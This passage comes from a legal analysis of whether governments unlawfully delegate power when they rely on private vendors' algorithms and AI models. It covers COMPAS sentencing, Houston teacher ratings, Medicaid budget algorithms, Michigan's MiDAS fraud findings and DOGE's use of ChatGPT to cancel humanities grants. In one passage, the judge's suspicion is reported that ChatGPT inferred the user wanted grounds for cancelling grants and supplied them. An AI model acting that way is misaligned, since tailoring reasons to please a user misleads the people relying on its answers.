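- a government lawyer with supervisory authority is personally involved;
- only the government's lawyers can decide whether to settle;
- the defendants can contact the lead government lawyer directly, without going through the private firm.

The court recognised that public lawyers might depend on the private firms' expertise and feel obliged to see them paid, but it did not think this was enough to disqualify the firms. An official who relies on a vendor's model could be in much the same position, especially if nobody else at the agency knows how the model works.

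These rules come from the courts' authority over lawyers, so they do not bind an agency that buys software or medical reviews. WISeR still compares poorly with them. CMS can discipline a company, but no CMS official is personally involved when the company refuses a treatment. The only required review of the refusal is by the company's own clinician, and a doctor who wants to contest it before treating the patient has to go back to the company.

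The California terms would also be much harder to meet for a benefits programme than for a lawsuit. The lead-paint litigation was a single case that a supervising lawyer could follow closely for years. The official at the hypothetical benefits agency has six minutes for each of 15,000 denials a year.

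## What have courts ruled when governments relied on algorithms?

No court appears to have ruled on the AI in the WISeR scheme, but people have been suing over simpler government algorithms for more than a decade. Most of them argued that nobody would tell them how a program had reached its result, not that the government had given public power to a private company.

### A secret score at sentencing

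Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a 2013 drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely an offender is to commit another crime. Northpointe, which owned COMPAS, treated how the program weighs each fact as a trade secret. Loomis scored high on all three risk scales. The judge cited the risk assessment when he ruled out probation. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five more under supervision.

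In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that due process gave him a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and that he could not test the accuracy of a secret formula. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected this argument. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley reasoned that Loomis could check the facts behind the score because they came from public records and his own answers. The trial judge had also said that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score.

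The court did bar judges from using these scores to decide whether to send someone to prison or for how long, and it required them to give other reasons that independently support the sentence. A report that contains COMPAS scores must include a warning to the judge that the method is secret and that some studies have questioned whether it rates minority offenders too harshly. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

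Bradley's point about the inputs is weak. An offender can confirm that the program has his age right and still not know whether it gave his age too much weight. The ruling is easier to justify on the ground that the judge had the whole file and was free to ignore the score. But a judge who doesn't know how a score was calculated will struggle to decide how much to discount it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, complained that the court had difficulty understanding how COMPAS worked.

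### Ratings that the school district could not check

Houston's school district used EVAAS, a program from the software company SAS Institute, to estimate from test results how much each teacher had contributed to pupils' progress. Teachers could lose their jobs over a low rating. SAS kept the code secret from both the district and the teachers, and the district did not verify the ratings.

The teachers' union sued. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith found that the teachers had no meaningful way to ensure their scores were correct, although the scores put constitutionally protected jobs at risk. The district had told teachers that correcting one score would mean rerunning the whole analysis, which might change everyone else's scores. Smith let the procedural due process claim go to trial. He dismissed a separate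 claim that the ratings were too unreliable for the district to use, because the Constitution requires only that such a policy be rational.

Smith did not order SAS to reveal its trade secrets. He thought the proper remedy was for the district to stop making such decisions with a formula that nobody could check. The district settled before trial and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on ratings that remained unverifiable.

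This answer is better than the one in *Loomis* because the agency, rather than the individual, bears the consequences of the vendor's secrecy. An agency using a hosted language model would find it harder to comply, though, because the vendor may have withdrawn the version that a claimant needs to check.

### Home-care budgets

West Virginia's Medicaid programme pays for care that lets people with intellectual and developmental disabilities live at home. A contractor, APS Healthcare, used a proprietary algorithm to set each person's yearly budget. Several people whose budgets had fallen sued the state. In *Michael T. v. Bowling* (2016), federal judge Thomas Johnston found that they were likely to win on due process and ordered the state to stop the cuts while the case continued. The recipients could appeal, but they did not know which facts the algorithm counted or how heavily, so they could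 not say what it had got wrong. The state later replaced the algorithm with another way of setting budgets.

In Arkansas, nurses used to visit people with disabilities and decide how many hours of home care they needed. In 2016 the state began using an algorithm to decide instead. Health researchers had developed the method, and a software company had programmed it. Nurses still asked people questions, but the algorithm sorted them into levels of care. The Regulatory Review states that the algorithm harmed nearly half of the state's Medicaid recipients. That figure can only be right if it refers to people in the home-care programme, since most people on Medicaid receive no home care.

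A federal judge found in 2016 that Arkansas's letters did not explain the cuts well enough. State law also requires agencies to tell the public about a proposed rule and invite comments. In a second case, in state court, Judge Wendell Griffen barred the state from using the algorithm in 2018 because its public notice had not made clear that a program would replace the nurses' judgement. The litigation also revealed errors in the software, which had failed to count some people's cerebral palsy properly. The state moved to a different system in 2019.

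The Arkansas rulemaking claim did not depend on secrecy, and it could apply more broadly than the due process claims. If replacing a nurse with a formula changes a rule, then replacing one formula with another may change it too. A claimant could argue that a state agency must announce a vendor's update and take comments before adopting it, at least when the update makes the test for a benefit stricter. Griffen did not have to decide that question, and the argument would be weaker for an update that only corrected a coding error.

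### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan went further than the other states and automated fraud accusations. From October 2013 to August 2015, its unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to look for discrepancies between what claimants and employers had reported. When it found one, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used. If the claimant didn't answer satisfactorily in time, the system could issue a finding of fraud without anyone at the agency reviewing the case. The agency then demanded the benefits back, with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

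A state review of about 22,000 of these automatic findings concluded that 93%, or roughly 20,000, were wrong. That rate does not apply to the period's other fraud findings, in which agency staff took part.

Several claimants sued state officials and three companies. FAST Enterprises had built the system, SAS had supplied fraud-detection software, and CSG Government Solutions had helped manage the project. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), the Sixth Circuit considered whether the officials were immune. Officials are normally immune unless they violated a clearly established right. The court held that the claimants had alleged such a violation by claiming that the state took their property without adequate notice or a fair chance to respond. It dismissed their claims of unequal treatment and unlawful seizure.

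The Sixth Circuit assumed at that stage that the claimants' account was true, as the federal trial court had when it refused to dismiss the claims against the companies. The trial court thought the companies would be state actors if the claimants proved their allegation that the companies had worked jointly with the agency, but it did not find that any company was a state actor.

Supreme Court cases support arguments on both sides of whether a company that supplies an algorithm to the government is a state actor. In *West v. Atkins* (1988), the Court held that a private doctor whom a state paid to treat prisoners was a state actor, because the state had a duty to provide the care and had given the job to him. In *American Manufacturers Mutual Insurance Co. v. Sullivan* (1999), it held that private insurers were not state actors when they stopped paying for injured workers' treatment until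 a reviewer had decided whether it was necessary, because state law allowed this but left the choice to them. A company that runs a fraud detection system for a state agency is more like the prison doctor, while one that sells the agency a program but doesn't run it is harder to fit into either case.

If a vendor is a state actor, the people it harms can enforce constitutional limits against it directly. The vendor would still count as private under the private nondelegation doctrine, and its status as a state actor would not settle whether the agency should have given it the work.

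Other claimants sued the unemployment agency itself in state court. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held that they could seek damages from the agency for violating the state constitution, and the state agreed to settle for $20 million.

### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

A recent federal case concerns a general-purpose chatbot. The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds books, archives, museum exhibits and other work. Its chairperson awards the grants, normally after receiving a recommendation from a council of private citizens appointed by the President. In April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 of the agency's grants, worth over $100 million.

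Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, two young men from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), ran the process. President Trump had created DOGE within the Executive Office of the President. Neither man had previous experience in government or in awarding grants. Executive orders had required agencies to stop funding "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), and NEH's staff had already rated its grants by how closely they related to DEI. Fox wanted to find more grants to cancel among those the staff had marked "N/A".

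Fox submitted the short descriptions in the agency's spreadsheet to ChatGPT and asked whether each project related "at all to DEI". The reply had to begin with yes or no and give a reason, in under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI or know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. He and Cavanaugh did not read the grant applications. The projects ChatGPT labelled as DEI included an exhibit on the whaling industry, the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany and the preservation of old Boston Pops broadcasts.

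Fox combined these answers with the staff's ratings and sent lists to Michael McDonald, the acting chairman, without telling him about ChatGPT. McDonald replied that grants with no DEI component should continue, but added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. Fox sent termination letters from an address outside the agency, with McDonald's name typed as a signature. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived.

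The Authors Guild, three scholarly associations and several grant holders sued. On 7 May 2026, Judge McMahon (2026) ruled for them in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* on grounds of free speech, equal protection and lack of authority.

On free speech, the government relied on cases that allow it to choose what it funds. McMahon distinguished them because Congress had set the funding limits in those cases, whereas here Congress had told the agency to support work that reflected the country's diversity, and DOGE had treated that as a reason to cancel grants. The grants also funded private speech rather than the government's own, as the disclaimers in NEH-funded publications show. A new administration may set different priorities for future grants within the law, but it may not take back a grant because it dislikes the viewpoint. DOGE had cancelled 1,057 grants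 solely because of the DEI label. McMahon also held that DOGE had unlawfully penalised grants for their association with the Biden administration.

This ruling did not depend on whether the labels were accurate. With a better model, DOGE would have cancelled fewer grants by mistake, such as those for whaling exhibits, but it would still have been selecting grants by viewpoint.

The equal protection ruling rested on ChatGPT's answers and on Fox's earlier searches for words such as "Tribal", "Immigrant" and "Gay". ChatGPT had labelled a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans during Reconstruction, as DEI because the event affected Black civil rights. Fox testified that he agreed because the film was "focused on a singular race". He had not told ChatGPT to disregard race, sex or religion. McMahon held that the government had used these traits as criteria and could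 not justify doing so.

The government denied that it had classified anyone by a protected trait. This may be its best argument on appeal, because DOGE sorted projects by subject rather than grant holders by race or sex. But Fox's testimony makes it hard to claim that race played no part.

### Who had the authority to cancel them?

The ruling on authority comes closest to the concerns of the delegation cases. Congress gave NEH's chairperson, not DOGE, the power over its grants. The President could not give DOGE that power by executive order, and in any case he had directed its teams only to advise agency heads. The government had also told the Supreme Court, in separate litigation, that DOGE was purely advisory.

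McDonald testified that he had made the final decisions. McMahon, who called his signature a "fig leaf", did not believe him because he had deferred to DOGE in writing and could not explain why some grants had been kept.

That can be reconciled with *Consumers' Research*. The Supreme Court there accepted the FCC's approval of a private company's figures, however freely the agency gave it, but the FCC could have refused the figures. When McDonald objected to some of the cancellations, DOGE went ahead anyway. A judge can therefore examine whether the official who signed a decision was able to refuse, without asking how often the official did so.

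Establishing this took a great deal of evidence. In 2025, before the parties had exchanged evidence, McMahon thought the claim about authority unlikely to succeed. The government had given the court 27 documents as the complete record of the decision, and they contained nothing about AI or DOGE's role. After she ordered it to look again, it produced about 3,700 more. Someone who had only the letter, with McDonald's name on it, would have had no reason to suspect that a chatbot was involved.

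DOGE was a government body, so this is not a ruling on private nondelegation. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was not a defendant. The case is more like the D.C. Circuit's 2004 telephone case, which held that the FCC could not pass its decisions to other public bodies without Congress's permission. The comparison is loose, because the FCC had chosen to share its power, whereas DOGE took over NEH's.

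### Can a government blame the chatbot?

The government argued that if anything had classified the grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. McMahon compared this argument to the excuse used by Geraldine, a character played by the comedian Flip Wilson, that the devil had made her do it. She added that lawyers whom courts have punished for citing cases invented by AI could have offered the same excuse.

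Her legal reason was that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. The government could not name any grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's reasoning.

A case about a vendor-run benefits system would be harder than this one. Fox wrote the question himself, while a vendor may write the instructions, set the threshold and change both later. The agency would still be responsible for adopting the results, and a court that followed McMahon would probably not let it shift the blame for a violation of someone's rights. But the agency would have made fewer of the choices that she relied on.

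McMahon's reasoning also makes a private nondelegation claim harder to bring, because if the model is only the government's instrument, no private party made the decision. A challenger could answer that Fox left the meaning of DEI to a model that OpenAI had trained, so the company's choices helped determine which grants lost their funding. McMahon noted the missing definition but had no reason to consider whether its absence gave OpenAI any power.

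As The Regulatory Review points out, the reason a model gives for an answer may not be what produced the answer. McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted grounds for cancelling grants, and had supplied them. This possible mismatch did not matter much here, because Fox adopted ChatGPT's reasons and defended some of them under oath. It would matter more if an official accepted a model's recommendation and a claimant had to prove that it was based on race or religion.

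McMahon did not decide whether using a chatbot this carelessly is unlawful in itself. The plaintiffs had claimed that the mass cancellation was "arbitrary and capricious", which the Administrative Procedure Act forbids. That claim would have put the quality of the method in question, but McMahon declined to hear it after emergency orders from the Supreme Court in 2025 suggested that such claims about grants may belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which mainly hears demands for money from the government.

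Because the government had used one standard process, it was easier for the court to give everyone relief at once. The government argued that the court would have to examine each grant separately to see whether it really concerned DEI. McMahon answered that the label had determined the outcome for a grant whether or not it was correct, and she let the case proceed as a class action. People affected by the same vendor update might be able to use that reasoning if they challenged the update itself rather than the merits of each denial.

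She ordered the government to withdraw the termination letters and barred it from cancelling the grants again on similar grounds, but did not order it to pay the money immediately. The government appealed on 6 July 2026. According to the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), one of the plaintiffs, the government had to comply with the ruling during the appeal, and grant holders could apply to have their awards reinstated. Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* describes the equal protection question as pending before the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York. ACLS (2026) explains that the associations have a separate appeal in that court about NEH offices and programmes that the government closed.

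### Why people rely on due process

All these disputes except the NEH case involved states or a school district, so the claimants could not raise objections based on the federal separation of powers. They could have tried a state constitution's limits on delegation, as Protz did in Pennsylvania, but a federal statute, Section 1983, provides a convenient way to bring due process claims. It lets people sue state and local officials for violating their federal rights, and those who win can usually recover their lawyers' fees.

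The facts behind a due process claim are also easier to prove. The recipients in West Virginia had to show that they stood to lose benefits and could not find out why. To show that APS Healthcare was not subordinate to the state, they would have needed evidence about who could change the algorithm and how closely officials supervised the company. The agency and the vendor hold most of that evidence. Even with it, a claim under the private nondelegation doctrine would be unlikely to succeed, because the Supreme Court has not struck down a federal law under that doctrine since 1936.

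The legal claim plaintiffs bring affects what they gain by winning. An agency that loses a due process case can often comply by sending better notices and disclosing the formula, while keeping the vendor. Houston's settlement, for instance, allowed the school district to use the ratings again if teachers could verify them. None of the judges in these cases had to decide how much control a private company may have over a formula, or whether it may change the formula on its own.

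If the hypothetical benefits agency published every detail of its vendor's model and gave each rejected claimant a full explanation and a prompt hearing, it would probably satisfy the judges in Houston and West Virginia. Even then, the vendor's update could add 3,000 denials a year without any official having decided to make the test stricter. Hearings might correct some of those denials, but a hearing officer who applied the new test faithfully would uphold the rest.

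Due process also protects only people who have life, liberty or property at stake. Someone who already receives a benefit usually has a property interest in it, but a scholar applying for a discretionary grant usually has none in the grant. If an agency let a vendor's model reject the application, the scholar would need a different claim, such as one based on free speech or on the agency's lack of authority to hand over the decision.

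No reported decision appears to have applied the private nondelegation doctrine to a government's software. The closest dispute in the algorithm cases was over whether Michigan's vendors were state actors, but the claimants wanted to hold them responsible for unfair procedures, not to stop the state from using the vendors.

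## Is a vendor's AI a private decision-maker or only a tool?

No court has ruled on this question, so the fullest arguments about software and private delegation are in law journals. Some scholars compare a model to a measuring instrument in an official's hands. Others think the company behind the model shares in each decision, because its staff settled questions that officials never considered.

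### The case for calling it a tool

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, has defended the first view with several co-authors. *Regulating by Robot* (Coglianese and Lehr 2017) considers how far an agency could automate its decisions, including with a system that would choose a regulation and issue it automatically. In one example, officials at the federal workplace-safety agency write several possible rules and state a goal. A simulation predicts how employers would respond to each rule, and the program picks the one that best meets the goal.

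They thought Congress could authorise even this. A machine-learning program needs an objective function, a mathematical statement of what it should maximise or minimise. Courts have found an intelligible principle in an instruction as vague as acting in the "public interest", so a goal precise enough for a computer should provide one too.

They also explained why courts would be unlikely to treat a program like a private party. Courts distrust private parties because those parties may use public power for their own gain, and a program has no interests of its own. Officials specify the program and decide what to do with its output, much as the coal commission kept the final say over prices in *Sunshine Anthracite*. They also compared a program to a thermometer, because officials who use one to work out how cold fish should be in storage have not delegated anything to it.

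The measurement argument has some support in case law. In *Prometheus Radio Project v. FCC* (2004), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered limits on how many local radio stations one company could own. The limits depended on figures from Arbitron, a private company that measured radio audiences. The court found no improper delegation, because Arbitron only supplied a way to measure the market and the FCC still decided whether a combination of stations served the public interest. On Coglianese and Lehr's reading, Arbitron could even choose its own methods, which helps AI vendors.

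Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Assessing Automated Administration*, found "no intrinsic legal barriers" to agencies' use of AI. They added that people often make these decisions badly, and that results in disability claims, for example, vary markedly from one official to another. They also cited research suggesting that an algorithm could cut the number of people jailed before trial by up to 42% without increasing crime, or cut crime substantially without jailing more people.

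Findings like these are a good reason to use AI, but they do not show who holds the power. In the bail research, for example, somebody has to choose between fewer people in jail and fewer crimes.

Both articles attach a condition. Coglianese and Lehr assume that authorised officials specify the objective. Coglianese and Lai say that when a private company designs and runs the program, the people in charge must answer to the public through "active governmental input and oversight". Whether a vendor's model is only a tool therefore depends on what officials did, and some models will not qualify. In 2021, Coglianese and Erik Lampmann wrote about using government contracts to make algorithms accountable.

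The argument about precise goals works if Congress wrote the goal, but Coglianese and Lehr expected that agencies would more often adopt machine learning on their own initiative. The goal would then come from the agency or its vendor, and neither can supply the guidance that Congress left out. A large language model also has no objective function for the agency's task. Its developer trained it for general use, and the agency's instruction to recommend denial if the evidence is "insufficient" may be as vague as the statute.

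Coglianese and Lehr also relied on the courts' practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). A court would now decide for itself whether a statute that tells "the Secretary" to determine eligibility lets a model do it.

### The machine and the company behind it

*Privatizing Sentencing*, a note in the Columbia Law Review, examines delegation to the people who develop the algorithm rather than to the algorithm itself, which it describes as the typical focus of writing on this subject.

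Automating a government decision is separate from delegating it to a private party. If an agency's own staff built a model and let it decide claims, no private party would have power over the decisions, so the private nondelegation doctrine would not apply. A claimant could still argue that the statute required a human decision or that the procedure was unfair. If the agency instead hired a company whose clerks decided claims by hand, the doctrine would apply even though no machine was involved.

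A vendor-run model raises both issues, and Coglianese and Lehr's point about self-interest answers only the one about the machine, since the company does have interests. *Privatizing Sentencing* suggests that a firm selling risk scores might prefer a model that wrongly labels people high-risk, because a new crime by someone labeled low-risk would hurt its business more than a needless prison term would. The note gives no evidence that any firm has done this.

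The company's power also depends on how long it can keep making choices about the model. A company that supplies a fixed version makes all its choices before the agency adopts them, while one that hosts and updates the model keeps making them for as long as the contract runs.

*(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) discusses using AI to help govern AI, and considers only the AI system itself. It compares AI systems to government agencies, which know more than the legislators who created them and may drift from the purpose they were given. Administrative law addresses this by limiting an agency's task, requiring it to give reasons and inviting public comment. Caputo would let an AI research and propose a threshold for when a system needs a full safety evaluation, but thinks an accountable person might still have to accept or reject it.

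Those safeguards would help at a benefits agency too, but they would not change the company's role. Even if every recommendation came with a perfect explanation and an official approved the model's proposed threshold, the vendor could replace the model a week later.

### What a developer decides

*Privatizing Sentencing* describes how a developer builds a score that predicts whether an offender will commit another crime. The developer first has to define reoffending, which could mean an arrest or a conviction within one, five or ten years. With a longer period, more people in the data count as reoffenders, and the software finds different patterns. The developer also decides which places the data comes from, how to fill in missing records, which facts to use, and where "low" risk ends and "medium" begins.

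A judge who receives the score sees none of this. In one Wisconsin case, Paul Zilly had agreed with prosecutors to spend a year in jail for theft. After seeing his COMPAS score, the judge rejected the deal and gave him two years in prison and three under supervision. The judge later reduced the sentence and said that without COMPAS he would probably have given Zilly a year and a half. The note calls this only an anecdote, but it is the judge's own account of how a company's score lengthened a sentence.

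According to the note, a court is unlikely to strike down the use of these scores as an unlawful delegation. The note proposes that state legislatures give the main choices to sentencing commissions, public bodies whose members typically include judges, prosecutors, public defenders and academics. A commission would choose the data, define reoffending and set an acceptable error rate. Developers would have to report how accurate their scores were for different groups. An Idaho law already requires publication of the records used to build a pretrial risk tool, but it leaves the design to an unidentified "builder".

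This division of labour is sensible because the company would still do the engineering. But a commission would have to review an approved tool again whenever the company changed it. An overall error rate also leaves an important choice open, because a model can make two kinds of error.

### Who chose the threshold?

Suppose the invented benefits agency's vendor adds a fraud score. Of the 100,000 claims each year, 2,000 are fraudulent. The system denies any claim whose score *s* reaches the threshold *t*, with these invented results:

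| Threshold *t* | Frauds caught | Frauds missed | Honest claimants denied | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 1,500 |
| 0.80 | 1,400 | 600 | 2,000 | 2,600 |
| 0.70 | 1,700 | 300 | 6,000 | 6,300 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 catches 400 more frauds but denies 1,500 more honest people. Lowering it again, to 0.70, catches another 300 frauds and denies another 4,000 honest people.

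Whether either change is worthwhile depends on how bad each kind of error is. If *F* is the harm from missing one fraud and *W* the harm from denying one honest claimant, then

total harm = *F* × frauds missed + *W* × honest claimants denied.

The first change reduces total harm only if 400*F* is greater than 1,500*W*, so a missed fraud must be more than 3.75 times as bad as a wrongful denial. The second requires 300*F* to be greater than 4,000*W*, a ratio of more than about 13. Anyone who thinks 0.80 is the best of these thresholds is therefore assuming, perhaps without realising it, that a missed fraud is between 3.75 and about 13 times as bad as a wrongful denial.

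The most accurate setting would be 0.90, which produces the fewest errors. If the vendor defends its choice on that ground, it is treating *F* and *W* as equal, and many people would disagree. An honest claimant may lose the family's only income, while the agency may be able to recover money it paid to a fraudster.

If officials looked at this table and picked 0.80, they made the policy. They also made it if they told the vendor to catch at least 70% of fraud with as few wrongful denials as possible, because 0.80 is the setting in the table that does this. But if the vendor delivered the system set to 0.80 and nobody at the agency asked why, the vendor decided how many honest people the agency would turn away.

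Amazon's face-matching service, Rekognition, had such a setting, a default confidence threshold of 80%, although Amazon's documentation recommended at least 99% for many police uses. *Procurement as Policy* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2019) describes a test in which the American Civil Liberties Union used the default setting and the service wrongly matched 28 members of Congress, about 5% of the total, with people in a database of arrestees. Black and Latino members were overrepresented among the false matches.

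A police department that kept the default threshold would have used the company's setting against the company's own advice. Since the department could have changed it, this looks more like government carelessness than private control. A threshold that the customer can't see or change is a much better example of private control.

Even an agency that sets the number itself has to remeasure the errors after each vendor update, or it may lose the balance it chose.

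### Arithmetic or policy?

In *Consumers' Research*, the private company made no policy, and for the revenue figures it only added up numbers that the carriers supplied. An AI vendor's computer also does only arithmetic, as the vendor could argue, but somebody had to choose the formula. The vendor may have chosen both the facts that its model counts and the method that determines their weights.

The company's expense forecasts are a closer comparison because they required judgement. The Supreme Court accepted them, so a private body can evidently do more than arithmetic. But the FCC's rules had already settled the policy questions, and the actual bills would show whether a forecast was right.

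A fraud score can work in a similar way if the law defines fraud and the agency investigates enough claims to find out how often the model is wrong, including some approved claims to find out how much fraud it misses. A model that decides whether medical evidence is "insufficient" is harder to check, because two careful doctors could disagree about a file and nothing that happened later would prove either wrong. If the agency hasn't said how much evidence is enough, the model's answer supplies part of the standard.

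The thermometer comparison fails at the same point. A fish's temperature doesn't depend on who made the thermometer, a second thermometer can check the first, and an official decides how cold is cold enough. Bell (2021) raises the further difficulty that administrative law expects agencies to judge people individually by criteria they have announced, while an AI system can be opaque and rely on correlations that make no intuitive sense. An agency can announce a maximum temperature for fish much more easily than the criteria such a system uses.

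Courts have dealt before with policy choices built into numerical systems, in cases that Mulligan and Bamberger collect. In *Pickus v. United States Board of Parole* (1974), the D.C. Circuit considered a table that gave the range of months a federal prisoner would serve, based on the severity of the offence and a numerical score. The judges agreed that calculating the score was "a purely mechanical operation", but held that the Board should have let the public comment before adopting the system, because its consequences were so significant.

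In *Hoctor v. U.S. Department of Agriculture* (1996), a regulation required "appropriate" fences around dangerous animals, and an internal memorandum required those fences to be eight feet high. Judge Richard Posner of the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, refused to treat the memorandum as merely interpreting the regulation. He reasoned that the more specific a number is, the harder it is to say that the regulation contained it all along. In 1990, the D.C. Circuit sent back a safety agency's decision about carbon monoxide monitors in mines because the agency had considered how often the monitors would miss a danger but not how often they would raise false alarms.

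These cases concern choices that agencies made themselves, so they do not decide whether a private company may make such choices. But they help a claimant whose agency calls the fraud threshold a technical setting. The claimant could argue that the threshold is policy, whereas the telephone company could make no policy. The government would reply that a choice can be important enough to need public comment without being "policy" in the sense that matters for private delegation. That reply is reasonable for small settings, but less so for one that determines how many honest people lose their benefits.

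### Treating a purchase as a policy decision

Mulligan and Bamberger mainly object that agencies buy AI as they would any other product. Federal law normally requires an agency to publish a proposed rule and invite comments, but exempts matters relating to contracts. Usually only a losing bidder can challenge the award of a contract. A claimant whose benefits will depend on the model therefore has no say when the agency buys it.

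An agency may not know much about the algorithm it uses. Mulligan and Bamberger cite a study by Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, who sent public-records requests to 42 agencies in 23 states about six algorithmic programs. Only Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, supplied both the algorithm and substantial detail about how it was developed. Most of the others had no record of what problem the program was supposed to solve. Such an agency can hardly claim to have specified the algorithm's objective, as Coglianese and Lehr's argument requires.

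Another of their examples is less helpful on private power. In 2002, the Department of Agriculture barred several grocery stores that served Muslim East African families from accepting food stamps, after a computer system flagged their sales as suspicious. The signs of fraud included large purchases minutes apart and totals in whole dollars. But the customers often shopped in groups, ordered meat by price instead of weight, and sometimes bought a whole goat. The assumption that fraud looks the same in every community was a policy choice hidden in software, but Mulligan and Bamberger do not say that a private vendor made it.

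Mulligan and Bamberger would have agencies give reasons for the main design choices, with help from technical experts and public participation. This has some precedent, since the Department of Agriculture voluntarily gave up the exemption for contracts from 1971 to 2013. They also warn that a system which keeps learning in use blurs the line between carrying out policy and making it. Reasons given at purchase would therefore not cover the vendor's later updates.

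They also would not cover software that never goes through a normal purchase. Tech Policy Press' *Want Accountable AI in Government?* raises this problem for local governments, where AI proposals may bypass the usual bidding process. Engstrom (2024), in *The Automated State*, counts poor oversight of purchased systems among the concerns that earlier technologies also raised.

*The Administrative State and Artificial Intelligence* (Haim, 2024) takes a position between tool and decision-maker. Haim thinks many government algorithms work like an agency's internal management, guiding staff as a supervisor's instructions do. If a model binds the staff who decide unemployment claims, the agency may have to adopt it as a formal rule, with public comment. If the model does not bind them, it may count as guidance, which the agency can change much more easily.

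The comparison with a supervisor works best when the agency controls the software. When a vendor updates a hosted model on its own schedule, the instructions to staff can change without a supervisor issuing new ones.

### Should the company answer for the harm?

Crawford and Schultz (2019), in *AI Systems as State Actors*, argue that courts should make vendors liable by treating them as state actors. They found that many state governments, when sued over an algorithm, said they could neither explain nor fix a system they had bought.

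A private company can become a state actor by performing a traditional and exclusive government function, by acting under government direction or compulsion, or by acting jointly with the government. *AI Systems as State Actors* contrasts AI vendors with companies that supply word processors or web browsers, because an AI vendor may supply the "core logic" of the decision that violates someone's rights.

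This contrast is useful, but a vendor would still have to meet one of the legal tests. The first will often be hard to meet, because private insurers also screen claims and look for fraud. Joint action is more promising when a vendor runs the system day to day, as the claimants alleged in Michigan.

The more closely an agency directs its vendor, the more easily it can show that the vendor was subordinate, which defeats a private nondelegation claim. But close direction also makes it easier for a claimant to show that the vendor acted for the government.

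Liability would give vendors a reason to avoid discrimination and unfair procedures. But vendors might still set the threshold, because one that applied a strict threshold evenly and explained every denial might not violate anyone's constitutional rights.

### When the expertise belongs to the vendor

Calo and Citron (2021), in *The Automated Administrative State*, examine why agencies have so much power. The usual justification is that agencies are expert and can respond quickly to new conditions. Calo and Citron argue that an agency gives up this "expertise and nimbleness" when it automates. They still want agencies to adopt technology, but only where it strengthens the justification for agencies' power.

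This is a better argument about good government than about existing law, because an agency does not lose its statutory powers when its staff become less expert. Coglianese and Lai could also answer that a model that predicts better than the staff adds to the agency's expertise, and that an updated model may respond to new kinds of fraud faster than a new regulation could.

When a vendor runs the model, however, much of that expertise and speed belongs to the company. This could weaken the agency's position under the subordination test, which depends on surveillance as well as authority. The benefits agency may have full legal power to reject a threshold of 0.80, but it can't use that power sensibly if nobody on its staff knows what effect 0.70 or 0.90 would have. Staff who couldn't build the model could still read a table of its errors, if the vendor gives them one or lets them run the tests.

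## Does a right to override keep the decision in public hands?

The official at the hypothetical benefits agency can reject any denial that the vendor's model recommends, so formally a public officer makes every decision. But the official has six minutes for each file and had no say in how strict the model is. Whether the decision is still the government's depends on what kind of power the law requires an official to keep, and whether officials who work with such systems have it in practice.

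### Two readings of the power to refuse

On a formal reading, a decision stays in public hands if the official may lawfully refuse and nothing takes effect until the official agrees, however rarely the official refuses. *Consumers' Research* comes close to this reading. So do two state decisions about risk scores at sentencing, both discussed in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021). In *Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010), the Indiana Supreme Court left the weight of the scores to the "sound discernment and discretion of trial judges", and the Wisconsin Supreme Court later did much the same in *Loomis*.

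The best argument for the formal reading is that it makes an identifiable person responsible. An official who could have overridden a bad denial can't blame the vendor for it, and voters and legislators know whom to hold to account. Courts can also apply the test by reading a statute or a contract. If they asked whether the official had really thought about a file, they would have to question officials about their reasoning in thousands of cases. Agency heads have always signed decisions that their staff prepared, and many of those decisions would fail this stricter test too.

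On a functional reading, the official must also be able to form a judgement about the case. The D.C. Circuit's 2004 rule against rubber-stamping supports this reading. One Florida court similarly paid attention to what traffic officers looked at before they approved a citation. Some legislatures have written the idea into statutes. Washington State, for instance, lets public agencies use facial recognition in certain cases only if high-impact decisions receive "meaningful human review".

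The argument for this reading is that courts tolerate private advice because a disinterested official stands between the adviser and the person affected. An official who can't tell a good recommendation from a bad one gives that person no protection, even with full legal power to refuse. The comparison with agency staff is also imperfect, because staff are public employees whom the agency head can question and dismiss.

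The main difficulty is proving that the machine unduly influenced the reviewer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis of the European Union's AI law, points out that some of the tasks people oversee have no stable right answer, which makes such influence hard to prove. If the question is whether medical evidence is "sufficient", an official's agreement with the model proves little. A court could avoid much of this problem by examining the conditions of the review instead of the reviewer's mind. A witness can testify about how many minutes the official had and which documents.

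The functional reading better fits the purpose of the subordination test, but a federal court applying the Constitution today would probably start from the formal reading. A court has more room to use the functional reading when the claim is that the agency exceeded its statute.

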